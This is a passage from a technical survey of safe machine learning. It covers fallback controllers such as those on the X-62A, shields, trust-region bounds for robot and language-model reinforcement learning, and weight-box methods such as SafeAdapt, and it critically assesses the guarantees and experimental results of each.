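Kim and Ng also simulated a Boeing 747 whose controller kept estimating how noisy its sensors were. A bug in the learning program gave each update a small chance of pushing the estimate below zero. When that happened, standard design software returned settings that made the controller ignore its sensors, and the aircraft went into growing oscillations. With the acceptance test, the algorithm rejected those settings and the aircraft stayed stable.

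### Machine-learning agents on a fighter jet

The US Air Force has used a trusted fallback for machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. According to Calspan (2022), a contractor that works on the aircraft, the original flight computer keeps running alongside the experimental system, and either the safety pilot or the aircraft can disengage the experimental system. The Air Current reports that "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. This follows the Simplex pattern, with a human taking over at the end. Confidence in the safety trips rests on their use since the late 1990s rather than on a published proof.

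AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Four developers supplied agents (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, an agent flew the first dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights in all and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), the 21 flights came before the dogfights.

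An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the fallback's safety trips let the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Engineers loaded software changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence about those agents but not about the fallback. Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips activated. The agents had learned in simulation, so the flights tested rapidly replacing one version with another, not learning in the air.

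Flight tests of the same aircraft in September 2024 used a fallback with a mathematical guarantee. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a program that computes the recoverable set in flight by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. The state is recoverable if the simulated aircraft completes the turn without breaking a limit. They consider abrupt switching too disruptive, so the program blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the safety margin shrinks.

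A human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. This should not have happened under their model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. The violation did no harm, but it shows that even a careful proof holds only approximately on a real aircraft.

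Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes April 2026 tests of enhanced rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

### A shield without a model

All these methods need a model of the system. *Shielding* is a related approach in which a program corrects a learner's unsafe actions before they take effect. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) builds a shield that needs no model. Its method, ProSh, gives the learner a risk budget, the average future cost that it may still incur. A neural network called the backup critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The learner proposes a probability for each action and the budget that the action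 would use. If the average of these budgets, weighted by probability, exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average back within it.

At every stage of training, the expected cost is at most

d + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where d is the initial budget, γ is the discount factor for later costs, and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.05, the second term is 10, so an owner who set a budget of 10 could get an average cost of 20. Nobody can read off Δ during training, because that would require knowing the true lowest costs. The constraint is also soft, since it limits only an average. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield leaves room for near-optimal rewards, but only in deterministic environments.

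The tests of ProSh covered six simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. ProSh stayed under the cost limit throughout on the two speed tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two tasks where a robot must reach a goal among hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. ProSh also earned less reward on these goal tasks than two methods that restrict the size of each update, although both of those exceeded the limit. The one method that stayed safe on both goal tasks earned almost no reward.

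### Does a fallback hide unsafe learning?

One objection to all these designs is that a fallback hides unsafe learning instead of preventing it. In the simulated 747, for example, the design software returned the same faulty settings at every step after the noise estimate fell below zero. The aircraft flew on steadily with the last settings that had passed, so nothing in its flight showed that it could no longer adapt to its sensors.

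A fallback can also stop the learner from becoming safer. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, explains that while the fallback is in charge, a slightly unsafe proposal and a wildly unsafe one have the same result, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. The paper tests this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback steered the cart towards the centre of the track, while the learner had to reach a target up to 0.2 m away. With targets 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre, interventions became rarer at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled.

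Their alternative, AutoSafe, executes a mixture of the two actions:

action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is zero well inside the safe region and rises to one at its boundary, where the fallback takes over completely. The learner's action nearly always has some effect, so training can still improve the learner. In the cart experiment, λ fell as the learner improved. The table gives the average reward and number of safety violations over five runs of each of four simulated tasks.

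| Task | No fallback: reward / violations | Simplex: reward / violations | AutoSafe: reward / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 479 / 74 | 385 / 0 | 478 / 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −155 / 24 | −124 / 0 | −131 / 0 |
| Quadrotor drone | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50 | 741 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 602 / 1,896 | 1,881 / 0.2 | 2,015 / 0 |

The learner benefited most on the drone. A Simplex system has no violations when its assumptions hold, so the 50 violations on the drone mean that some assumption failed there. AutoSafe relies on the same kind of fallback, so its zero violations on that task are an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee. Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole, where the learner improved safely over three runs.

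The main reply to the objection is that Simplex guarantees the behaviour of the whole system even if the learner is unsafe. The X-62A can therefore carry what the head of the Test Pilot School, quoted in Prince's *The AI Test Force*, calls "very low-maturity software". A fallback can also expose unsafe learning if the operator counts the interventions. A long run of rejected settings would have revealed the bug in the 747, and the levelling-off did reveal the stalled learner on the cart. In the traditional design, Smolka and Stoller note, the baseline controller stays in control after a switch. This makes the switch hard to miss, but the system loses the benefit of the learner.

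This is a good reply as long as the fallback works. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, a learner that triggers it 10 times a year has about a 1% chance of an accident in that time, and a learner that triggers it 1,000 times a year has about a 63% chance. An operator who looks only at the accident record may not be able to tell these two learners apart until the fallback fails.

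## Trust regions, from robot control to language models

Unlike Simplex, which protects the system whatever the learner proposes, trust-region methods limit how far each update can change the learner's policy. The new policy must stay within the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for estimates made with the current one to be reliable. Researchers developed these methods on simulated robots, and a descendant called PPO is now the standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. The proof that performance never falls applies only to updates far smaller than those people use.

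### Why old data mislead about a new policy

A learner has to judge a new policy from data it collected with the current one. Those data show what happens after a single departure from the current policy. They reveal little about what happens after several, because the new policy may then reach situations the current one never visits.

Suppose a program decides every morning and evening whether to give a patient an extra dose of a drug. The current policy never gives one. From a few trials, the program knows that a single extra dose, at either time, improves the day's outcome by 1. It doesn't know that two extra doses on the same day worsen the outcome by 10. A new policy would give an extra dose with probability p each time. If the program adds up the effects it knows, it predicts a gain of 2p. The true gain is

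2p(1 − p) − 10p² = 2p − 12p²

At p = 0.05, the program predicts a gain of 0.10 and the true gain is 0.07. At p = 0.5, it predicts a gain of 1, but the patient's outcome worsens by 2. The error, 12p², comes entirely from days when the new policy departs from the old one twice, so it shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller.

### The improvement bound

In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford turned this observation into a theorem. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with discount factor γ. The *advantage* A(s, a) measures how much better it is to take action a in state s, and then return to the old policy, than to follow the old policy throughout. The true performance of a new policy is

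J(new) = J(old) + E[Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the new policy determines both the states and the actions. The learner has no data on the new policy's states, so it uses the old policy's states instead and lets the new policy choose only the actions. The result, L(new), is the *surrogate objective*. In the dosing example, L(new) − J(old) is the predicted gain of 2p.

Kakade and Langford bounded the surrogate's error for one kind of update, in which the new policy follows the old one most of the time and a different policy with probability α. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any two policies:

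J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, and α is the largest *total variation distance* between the policies across all states. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Their proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let both policies draw on the same random numbers. They can then choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in every state.
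2. The probability that they have agreed on every action before step t is at least (1 − α)ᵗ. In that case they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error at that step.
3. If they have disagreed, they may be in different states. The new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2αε in size, so the two averages can differ by at most 4αε.
4. The expected error at step t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Adding up the discounted errors gives at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

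The penalty contains α squared because an error requires the two policies to disagree twice, first to reach a different state and then again in that state.

α² is never larger than the largest KL divergence in any state, so the penalty is at most C × KL, where KL is that largest divergence and C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Suppose the learner always adopts the policy with the highest value of L − C × KL. Keeping the old policy would score exactly J(old), so the new policy must perform at least that well. This guarantee holds for any number of updates, provided the learner knows the advantages exactly and the environment does not change.

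### How far practice departs from the proof

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that such a large penalty makes the steps too small to be practical. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they set at 0.01. The limit applies to the average divergence over visited states rather than the largest value, and the algorithm does not account for errors in the estimated advantages.

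The bound does not guarantee any gain at these settings. If the divergence reached 0.01 in the worst state, the penalty would be 396, while the surrogate's predicted gain could be at most 20. For the bound to guarantee a gain, the largest divergence would have to be below about 0.000026, nearly 400 times smaller.

TRPO nevertheless worked well in simulation. It learned to make three robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. On a simple pole-balancing task, Schulman and colleagues could also limit the largest divergence, as the theory requires, and learning was only somewhat slower. TRPO also played seven Atari games with the same settings and scored reasonably on all seven, although it beat earlier methods on only some. A final check shrank any step that broke the divergence limit or failed to improve the surrogate.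 Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

### Adding safety costs

TRPO protects only the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the same reasoning to a safety cost that must stay below a limit d. At each update, their method, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. They prove that the new policy's true expected cost is then at most

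d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. Unlike TRPO's bound, this one depends on the average divergence, which an algorithm can actually estimate. The bound also doesn't grow from one update to the next, because it always starts from d.

However, the margin is very wide. With TRPO's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, any policy's discounted cost is at most 100, so with d = 10 the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.064.

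Even this bound holds only if the algorithm solves each update exactly, using the true averages. CPO uses samples and linear approximations, so it sometimes breaks the constraint. When no allowed step would restore it, CPO makes an update that reduces the cost without regard to reward. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

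In the CPO simulations, robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit through most of training. Another method, which adjusts a penalty as it learns, usually ended up within the limit but often exceeded it during training. Fixed penalties were hard to set. With a penalty of 1, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

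The surrogate cost can also be wrong because most safety benchmarks limit the undiscounted total cost of a fixed-length episode, whereas CPO's estimate assumes a discounted cost over an endless future. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the estimate's relative error exceeded 1.0 on a very simple task, meaning that it missed by more than the change it was supposed to predict. Their alternative computes how the cost of the whole episode responds to small changes in the weights, which requires a differentiable simulator or learned model.

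### PPO and the problem with clipping

TRPO is complicated to run on large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a much simpler method. For each action in the data, PPO computes the ratio r between the new policy's probability of that action and the old policy's. It then maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. If an action turned out better than expected, the learner gains nothing by raising its probability more than 20%. If the action turned out worse, the learner gains nothing by cutting its probability more than 20%.

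"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares ways of limiting updates on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 1 means the best result on each task. Clipping scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. With no limit, the score was −0.39, mainly because training on one task produced a policy far worse than random behaviour. Limiting updates therefore mattered much more than the choice of limit.

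Clipping doesn't keep the policy inside a trust region. Once an action's r passes 1.2, training on that action stops raising it, but nothing brings it back down, and training on other actions can raise it further because all actions share the same weights. *Mirror Learning* (2022) states that PPO does not limit the size of its updates. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) agrees that clipping defines no formal trust region, but notes that mirror-learning theory gives PPO a separate guarantee of improvement. Like TRPO's, that guarantee assumes an idealised learner with exact advantages.

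Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argued in February 2026 that clipping is especially unsuitable for language models, which choose each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from a huge vocabulary. The total variation distance between two policies is half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might choose. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the one token it happened to sample, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. They give two examples:

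| Change in the token's probability | Ratio r | PPO's response | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Clips the update | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows the update | 0.19 |

PPO blocks the first change and allows the second, even though the second moves 19 times as much probability. The rule therefore slows the learning of rare but useful words and allows changes large enough to destabilise training.

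Their replacement, DPPO, directly estimates the distance between the two policies. In its simplest form, it compares the sampled token's old and new probabilities and blocks further movement once the difference is too large. This fixes the problem in both examples but can still miss a shift among tokens the model did not sample. In tests on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPPO trained more stably and scored higher than GRPO, a common version of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

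In October, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* by comparing several measures of distance and ways of estimating them. Their best combination weights each token's contribution to the KL divergence by the token's probability. It raised average scores over the standard formulation by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding. These results are good reasons to replace clipping, but the paper gives no guarantee for language models, because its theorem still divides by (1 − γ)².

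### What happens without discounting

In robot control, a discount factor of 0.99 is a reasonable simplification. But a language model usually receives its reward only when an answer is complete, and the last token may determine whether the answer is right. Developers therefore train without discounting (γ = 1), which makes TRPO's penalty infinite.

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a formal result in *Fibration Policy Optimization*. They calculate that TRPO's theory permits updates within a total variation distance of (1 − γ)/(8γ). This limit is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.00013 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 it is zero, so the policy cannot change at all. They note that their theorem rules out this particular limit, not trust regions in general, and they treat the size of the region as a setting to tune.

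The region vanishes because the formula allows for errors over an endless future, whereas real answers end. For answers of at most T tokens and rewards no larger than ξ in size, Qi and colleagues prove a penalty of

2ξT(T − 1)α²

This is finite, so a useful trust region exists. In the dosing example, T = 2, ξ = 10 and α = p, so the penalty is 40p² and the guaranteed gain is 2p − 40p². The bound therefore guarantees an improvement for any p below 0.05. The true gain stays positive up to p = 0.167, so with two decisions the bound is about three times too conservative. It becomes much more conservative as the number of decisions grows.

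### An answer of 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the classical bound implies for a long answer. They assume that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the KL divergence is at most δ = 0.0001 at every token. This is a small change, about enough to move a token's probability from 50% to 50.7%. For T = 4,096, the surrogate's error is at most

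T(T − 1)δ = 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677

The true improvement can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless.

It is so large partly because it adds up the distances between the policies one token at a time. By the last token, the sum is 4,095 × 0.0071, or about 29, although no total variation distance can exceed 1. Li and colleagues add up KL divergences instead and convert the total into a distance at the end. The conversion takes a square root, so the distance at the last token is at most √(4,095 × 0.0001/2), or about 0.45. The error bound then grows with T to the power of 1.5 instead of T²:

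error ≤ (4/3) · T^1.5 · δ ≈ 35

They obtain still lower bounds by making further assumptions about the update.

| Bound | Largest possible error | Assumption beyond a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | None |
| Classical, with every distance capped at 1 | 113.8 | None |
| T^1.5 bound | 35.0 | None |
| T^1.5 bound with a known total variation distance | 24.7 | Distance of at most 0.005 per token |
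| Bound using the whole answer's KL divergence | 8.2 | Divergence of at most 0.01 for the whole answer |
| Bound using the whole answer's total variation distance | 4.1 | Distance of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole answer |

The figure of 8.2 depends on a strong assumption. A divergence of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens averages 0.0000024 per token, about one-fortieth of the permitted maximum.

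Li and colleagues' theorem certifies an update only if the surrogate gain exceeds the error bound. With a bound of 4.1, the surrogate would have to predict an improvement more than four times the largest possible one, so the theorem cannot certify any update with a believable predicted gain. They nevertheless describe the guarantee as the first "non-vacuous" one for long answers and point out that 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677.

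The T^1.5 bound falls below 1 only when the divergence per token is below about 0.0000029, some 35 times smaller than in the example. At a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound stays below 1 only for answers of up to about 380 tokens, compared with 100 under the classical bound. The figure of 8.2 falls below 1 if both the divergence per token and the divergence of the whole answer shrink about eightfold. Even a bound just below 1 is of little use, since a typical update improves accuracy by much less than 100 percentage points. Certifying a predicted gain of one percentage point with the T^1.5 bound would require a divergence below about 0.00000003 per token.

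Another way to avoid the problem is to treat the whole answer as a single action, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does, so that there are no later states where the surrogate could be wrong. If the learner weights each old answer's advantage by the answer's exact probability ratio, the weighted average equals the true gain. But that average is hard to estimate from a limited number of answers, because an answer's ratio is the product of its token ratios. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the ratio for a 4,096-token answer is about 5 × 10¹⁷, and one such answer would dominate the average.

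### Masking whole answers

With language models, the policy that generates answers can differ from the policy being trained even when their weights are identical. This happens because developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two programs round numbers differently. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In these models, a rounding difference can cause a different sub-network to be selected and change a token's probability by a factor of 900.

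PPO's clipping can make this worse. If rounding makes r very large for a token in an answer that scored badly, the minimum in PPO's formula selects the unclipped value, and the rounding error produces a huge update.

Trust Region Masking works in three steps:

1. The generating program stores the probabilities of all possible tokens as it writes.
2. The training program recomputes them and calculates the KL divergence at every token.
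3. If the divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, the training program leaves the whole answer out of the update.

Neither leaving out only the offending tokens nor leaving out whole answers restores the guarantee, because neither changes how far apart the two policies are. The theorem assumes that the divergence stays below the threshold in every context the model could reach. There is nothing to mask if that assumption holds, and the error bound no longer applies if it doesn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark and say that masking instead serves to test the assumption and remove the most damaging data.

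They recommend keeping at least 70% of answers unmasked as a rough check on the assumption, although even one masked answer shows that the assumption is false. They also prove a version of the theorem without the assumption, which subtracts the share of masked answers from the predicted improvement. If the program masks 30% of answers, the predicted gain must be more than 30 percentage points for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

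Masking also affects long answers more often, because they contain more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token has a 0.01% chance of doing so, the program masks about 4% of 400-token answers and 34% of 4,096-token answers. This could discourage a model from reasoning at length, so Li and colleagues suggest variants that average the error over the answer.

They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and measuring its accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition. Adding PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities and lowered accuracy. With masking, the gap stayed small and accuracy kept rising, whether the threshold was 0.05 for the largest divergence or 0.001 for the average. With looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002, training failed under either rule alone but succeeded when both were applied.

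These results come from one model and one competition, but they suggest that masking stabilises training. They don't show that the guarantee is the reason, because a threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the 4,096-token calculation. At that threshold, the T^1.5 bound, with its distances capped at 1, would allow an error of about 2,600 for an answer of that length.

### Why trust-region methods often work anyway

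One reason is a theorem that the surrogate and the true performance have the same slope at the current policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The theorem gives no bound on how small the step must be.

Another reason is that the bound assumes the worst case for every combination of departures. In most tasks, departures interact less than that. If two extra doses in the dosing example improved the outcome by 2, the surrogate would be exactly right for every p. Similarly, a language model that words an early sentence differently can usually still reach the right answer.

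Learners also collect fresh data after each update, so they can detect a bad step and reverse it. A bad step does little harm in a simulator, but in a system already in use, people would have to use the worse version until the next update.

The experiments support limiting the size of updates but don't show which of these explanations matters most. PPO's score of −0.39 without a limit and the failure of the loose masking thresholds both show that large steps can ruin training, but neither result helps an operator predict whether the next update will be safe. That would require a bound that holds at the step sizes in use, and nobody has one for long answers.

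Even a tight bound would apply only to the reward the system measures, in the environment where it collected its data. If the dosing program's reward leaves out side effects, every update could cause more of them without violating the theorem. And if the patients change, the old data may give wrong estimates of how well both the current policy and the new one perform.

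## SafeAdapt and limits on how far weights may move

Trust regions limit how much an update changes a policy's outputs, while other methods limit how far the weights themselves may move. The best known of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes movement but sets no hard limit. SafeAdapt, published in April 2026, computes a box around the current weights, proves that every policy in the box is safe on the old task, and keeps all later training inside it. The proof is sound, but the method only works on problems small enough for a program to check every dangerous situation.

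### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, consider a network that has learned task A and must now learn task B. EWC ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the springs. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix and estimates how sharply the error on task A rises when weight i moves.

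Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and retained the old. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, using a total score on which 10 meant human-level play in every game. With ordinary training, the score never rose above 1. With EWC, the network learned several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

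EWC can still fail in two ways. First, the importance estimates may be wrong. Noise in directions that F rated as irrelevant lowered the Atari scores, when it should have left them unchanged. Second, even with perfect estimates, the penalty resists movement but sets no limit on it. Take a weight with λ = 5,000 and F = 0.01. If the new task's loss has a constant slope of 5 with respect to that weight, the weight settles 5/(5,000 × 0.01) = 0.1 from its old value. If the new task offers ten times the reward, the slope is 50 and the weight moves by 1. If the policy is safe only while the weight stays within 0.2 of its old value, the larger reward makes it unsafe.

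### Checking a whole box of weights

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, replaced elastic penalties on weight changes with hard limits. Each weight must stay within an interval, and the intervals together form a box with one dimension per weight. If every network in the box performs well enough on the old task, training can move the weights anywhere inside it without rechecking that task.

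A box contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can test them one by one. *Interval bound propagation* instead carries ranges of values through the network. Suppose a network receives the input 2 and computes h = 2w. It scores a safe action as v·h and an unsafe one as u·h, and takes the action with the higher score. The weights are w = 1, v = 1.5 and u = 0.5, and each may move by up to 0.1.

1. Since w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, h lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
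2. The safe score is at least 1.4 × 1.8 = 2.52.
3. The unsafe score is at most 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32.

So the safe action wins everywhere in the box. The calculation is cautious because step 2 uses h = 1.8 and step 3 uses h = 2.2, although any one network has a single h. As a result, the method can certify this network only for movements below 0.25 per weight, although the safe action would keep winning up to 0.5. With ten hidden layers of this kind instead of one, the method's limit drops to about 0.05, while the true limit is still 0.5.

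In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest box of weights that interval bound propagation can certify. Each check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. If the developer knows the old task only through examples, the certificate also needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points of accuracy, provided the developer did not also use those examples to choose the box.

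The largest box is not always the most useful, because it may leave room to move in weights that the next task doesn't need. In one test on handwritten digits, a network confined to the largest box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used sample data from the second task to decide which weights should have room, but a developer can only do this if they can foresee the next task.

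### SafeAdapt in three phases

SafeAdapt applies this method to reinforcement learning. In Frozen Lake, one of its test environments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. In the new task, the holes are in different places, and the agent has to learn to cross the new grid while still knowing how to avoid the holes in the old one.

In **Phase 1**, an engineer writes a rule marking every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A program applies the rule to the old task and lists the *critical states*, where at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions in each. For example, a square with a hole to its right is critical, and its safe actions might be up, down and left.

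Phase 2 computes the box, within which each weight may move by up to αᵢ in either direction. The program maximises Σ log αᵢ, and so the box's volume, under the constraint that interval bound propagation proves every policy in the box safe in every critical state.

In phase 3, the agent learns the new task with PPO. After every step, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint.

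The search in phase 2 needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly, but the most probable action can change abruptly. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions. To ensure that the most probable action is safe, this total must exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. With M = 2, the threshold is two-thirds. A majority is not always enough, because if two safe actions have probabilities of 38% and 23% and an unsafe one has 39%, the agent takes the unsafe action even though the safe ones total 61%.

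The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, so the program can list every critical state.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The starting policy already exceeds the threshold in every critical state.
- In use, the agent always takes its most probable action.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Clipping keeps the weights in the box, where the safe actions' total probability exceeds M/(1 + M) in every critical state.
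2. Take a critical state with m safe actions. Since m is at most M, their total also exceeds m/(1 + m), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + m).
3. The unsafe actions share what is left, which is less than 1/(1 + m). None of them can be the most probable action, so the agent takes a safe one.
4. The other states have no unsafe actions, so the agent never takes one on the old task.

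This guarantee holds for any number of updates and any training algorithm, and unlike a shield, it needs no program to correct the agent's actions after deployment. But it covers only the old task, so the agent may still fall into the new holes. It also doesn't cover exploration, because PPO draws actions at random while it learns.

The second assumption is demanding because satisfying it amounts to working out the recoverable set. In the Simplex braking example, a car 30 m from the obstacle can no longer stop in time, so the engineer would have to mark every earlier action that leads to such a state as unsafe.

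### What the experiments found

SafeAdapt's developers compared it with EWC and with unrestricted PPO training. The table gives averages over ten runs, as *SafeAdapt* reports them.

| Environment and method | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: fully safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
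| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, all three methods mastered the new task, but only SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old one in every run. On a 4×4 grid, a share of 0.88 means the agent chose wrongly on one of eight critical squares. That mistake made nine of the ten unrestricted runs unsafe.

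The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC. SafeAdapt received the list of unsafe actions, while EWC had to estimate which weights mattered from at most 1,000 states of the old task. EWC also ran with only one penalty strength, λ = 5,000. It mastered the new lake every time, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety with little loss of performance there, though it would still not have given a guarantee.

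In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges them. The agents stayed safe in every run, whichever method was used, so SafeAdapt was safer only in critical states that the agents never reached. The SafeAdapt agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91, no better than with unrestricted training. The theorem doesn't rule out this loss because it guarantees only safety, and an agent can be safe without collecting any apples.

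The developers then tested larger lakes with the same size of network. SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task at every grid size. Its average reward on the new task was 1.00 on 4×4 and 6×6 grids and 0.88 on 8×8, where EWC and unrestricted training still scored 1.00. Two runs seem to be missing from the 8×8 results, because ten runs that each succeed or fail cannot average 0.88, while seven successes in eight runs can. The drop suggests that the box becomes more restrictive as the number of critical states grows, but one small drop is weak evidence for a trend.

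### In-Cell Learning: a box taken from the file format

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a box on language models with up to tens of billions of weights. This is possible at that scale because the box protects the released file, not the model's behaviour.

Developers often compress a model to 4 bits per weight before releasing it. The file stores one of 16 codes for each weight, plus a scale shared by a block of weights, so all values within an interval, or *cell*, round to the same code. For example, if a weight is stored as 0.030 and the neighbouring codes stand for 0.022 and 0.040, any value between 0.026 and 0.035 rounds to 0.030. If an update keeps every weight inside its cell, compressing the updated model with the original scales reproduces the released codes exactly. The update is a separate file, which the operator can remove at any time. Being able to recover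 the released file is useful where test reports and approvals refer to that exact file.

Their main method, CellFill, sets each weight to

w = ŵ + M · tanh(s·b)

where ŵ is the value in the released file, M is the distance to the nearer wall of the cell less a small margin, s is a fixed number and b is what training adjusts. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no training step can push a weight out of its cell.

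Liu and colleagues use a chain of eight claims to argue that a released file can keep learning. They proved one claim, tested six by measurement and left the last open.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cells contain models that work well | Measured | Predictions improved steadily along the path from the compressed weights to the original ones |
| The limit holds, and an operator can check its precondition before training | Measured | In an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion limited weights kept their codes through six updates |
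| Training cannot leave the cells | Proved | The formula for w |
| The cells have room for new knowledge | Measured | Models recalled 83–99% of a set of real facts |
| The model can use that knowledge | Measured | It answered 78–88% of the questions about obscure facts that the released model had got wrong |
| An operator can estimate how much will fit | Measured in part | The model's accuracy beforehand predicted the gain, but other estimates failed badly |
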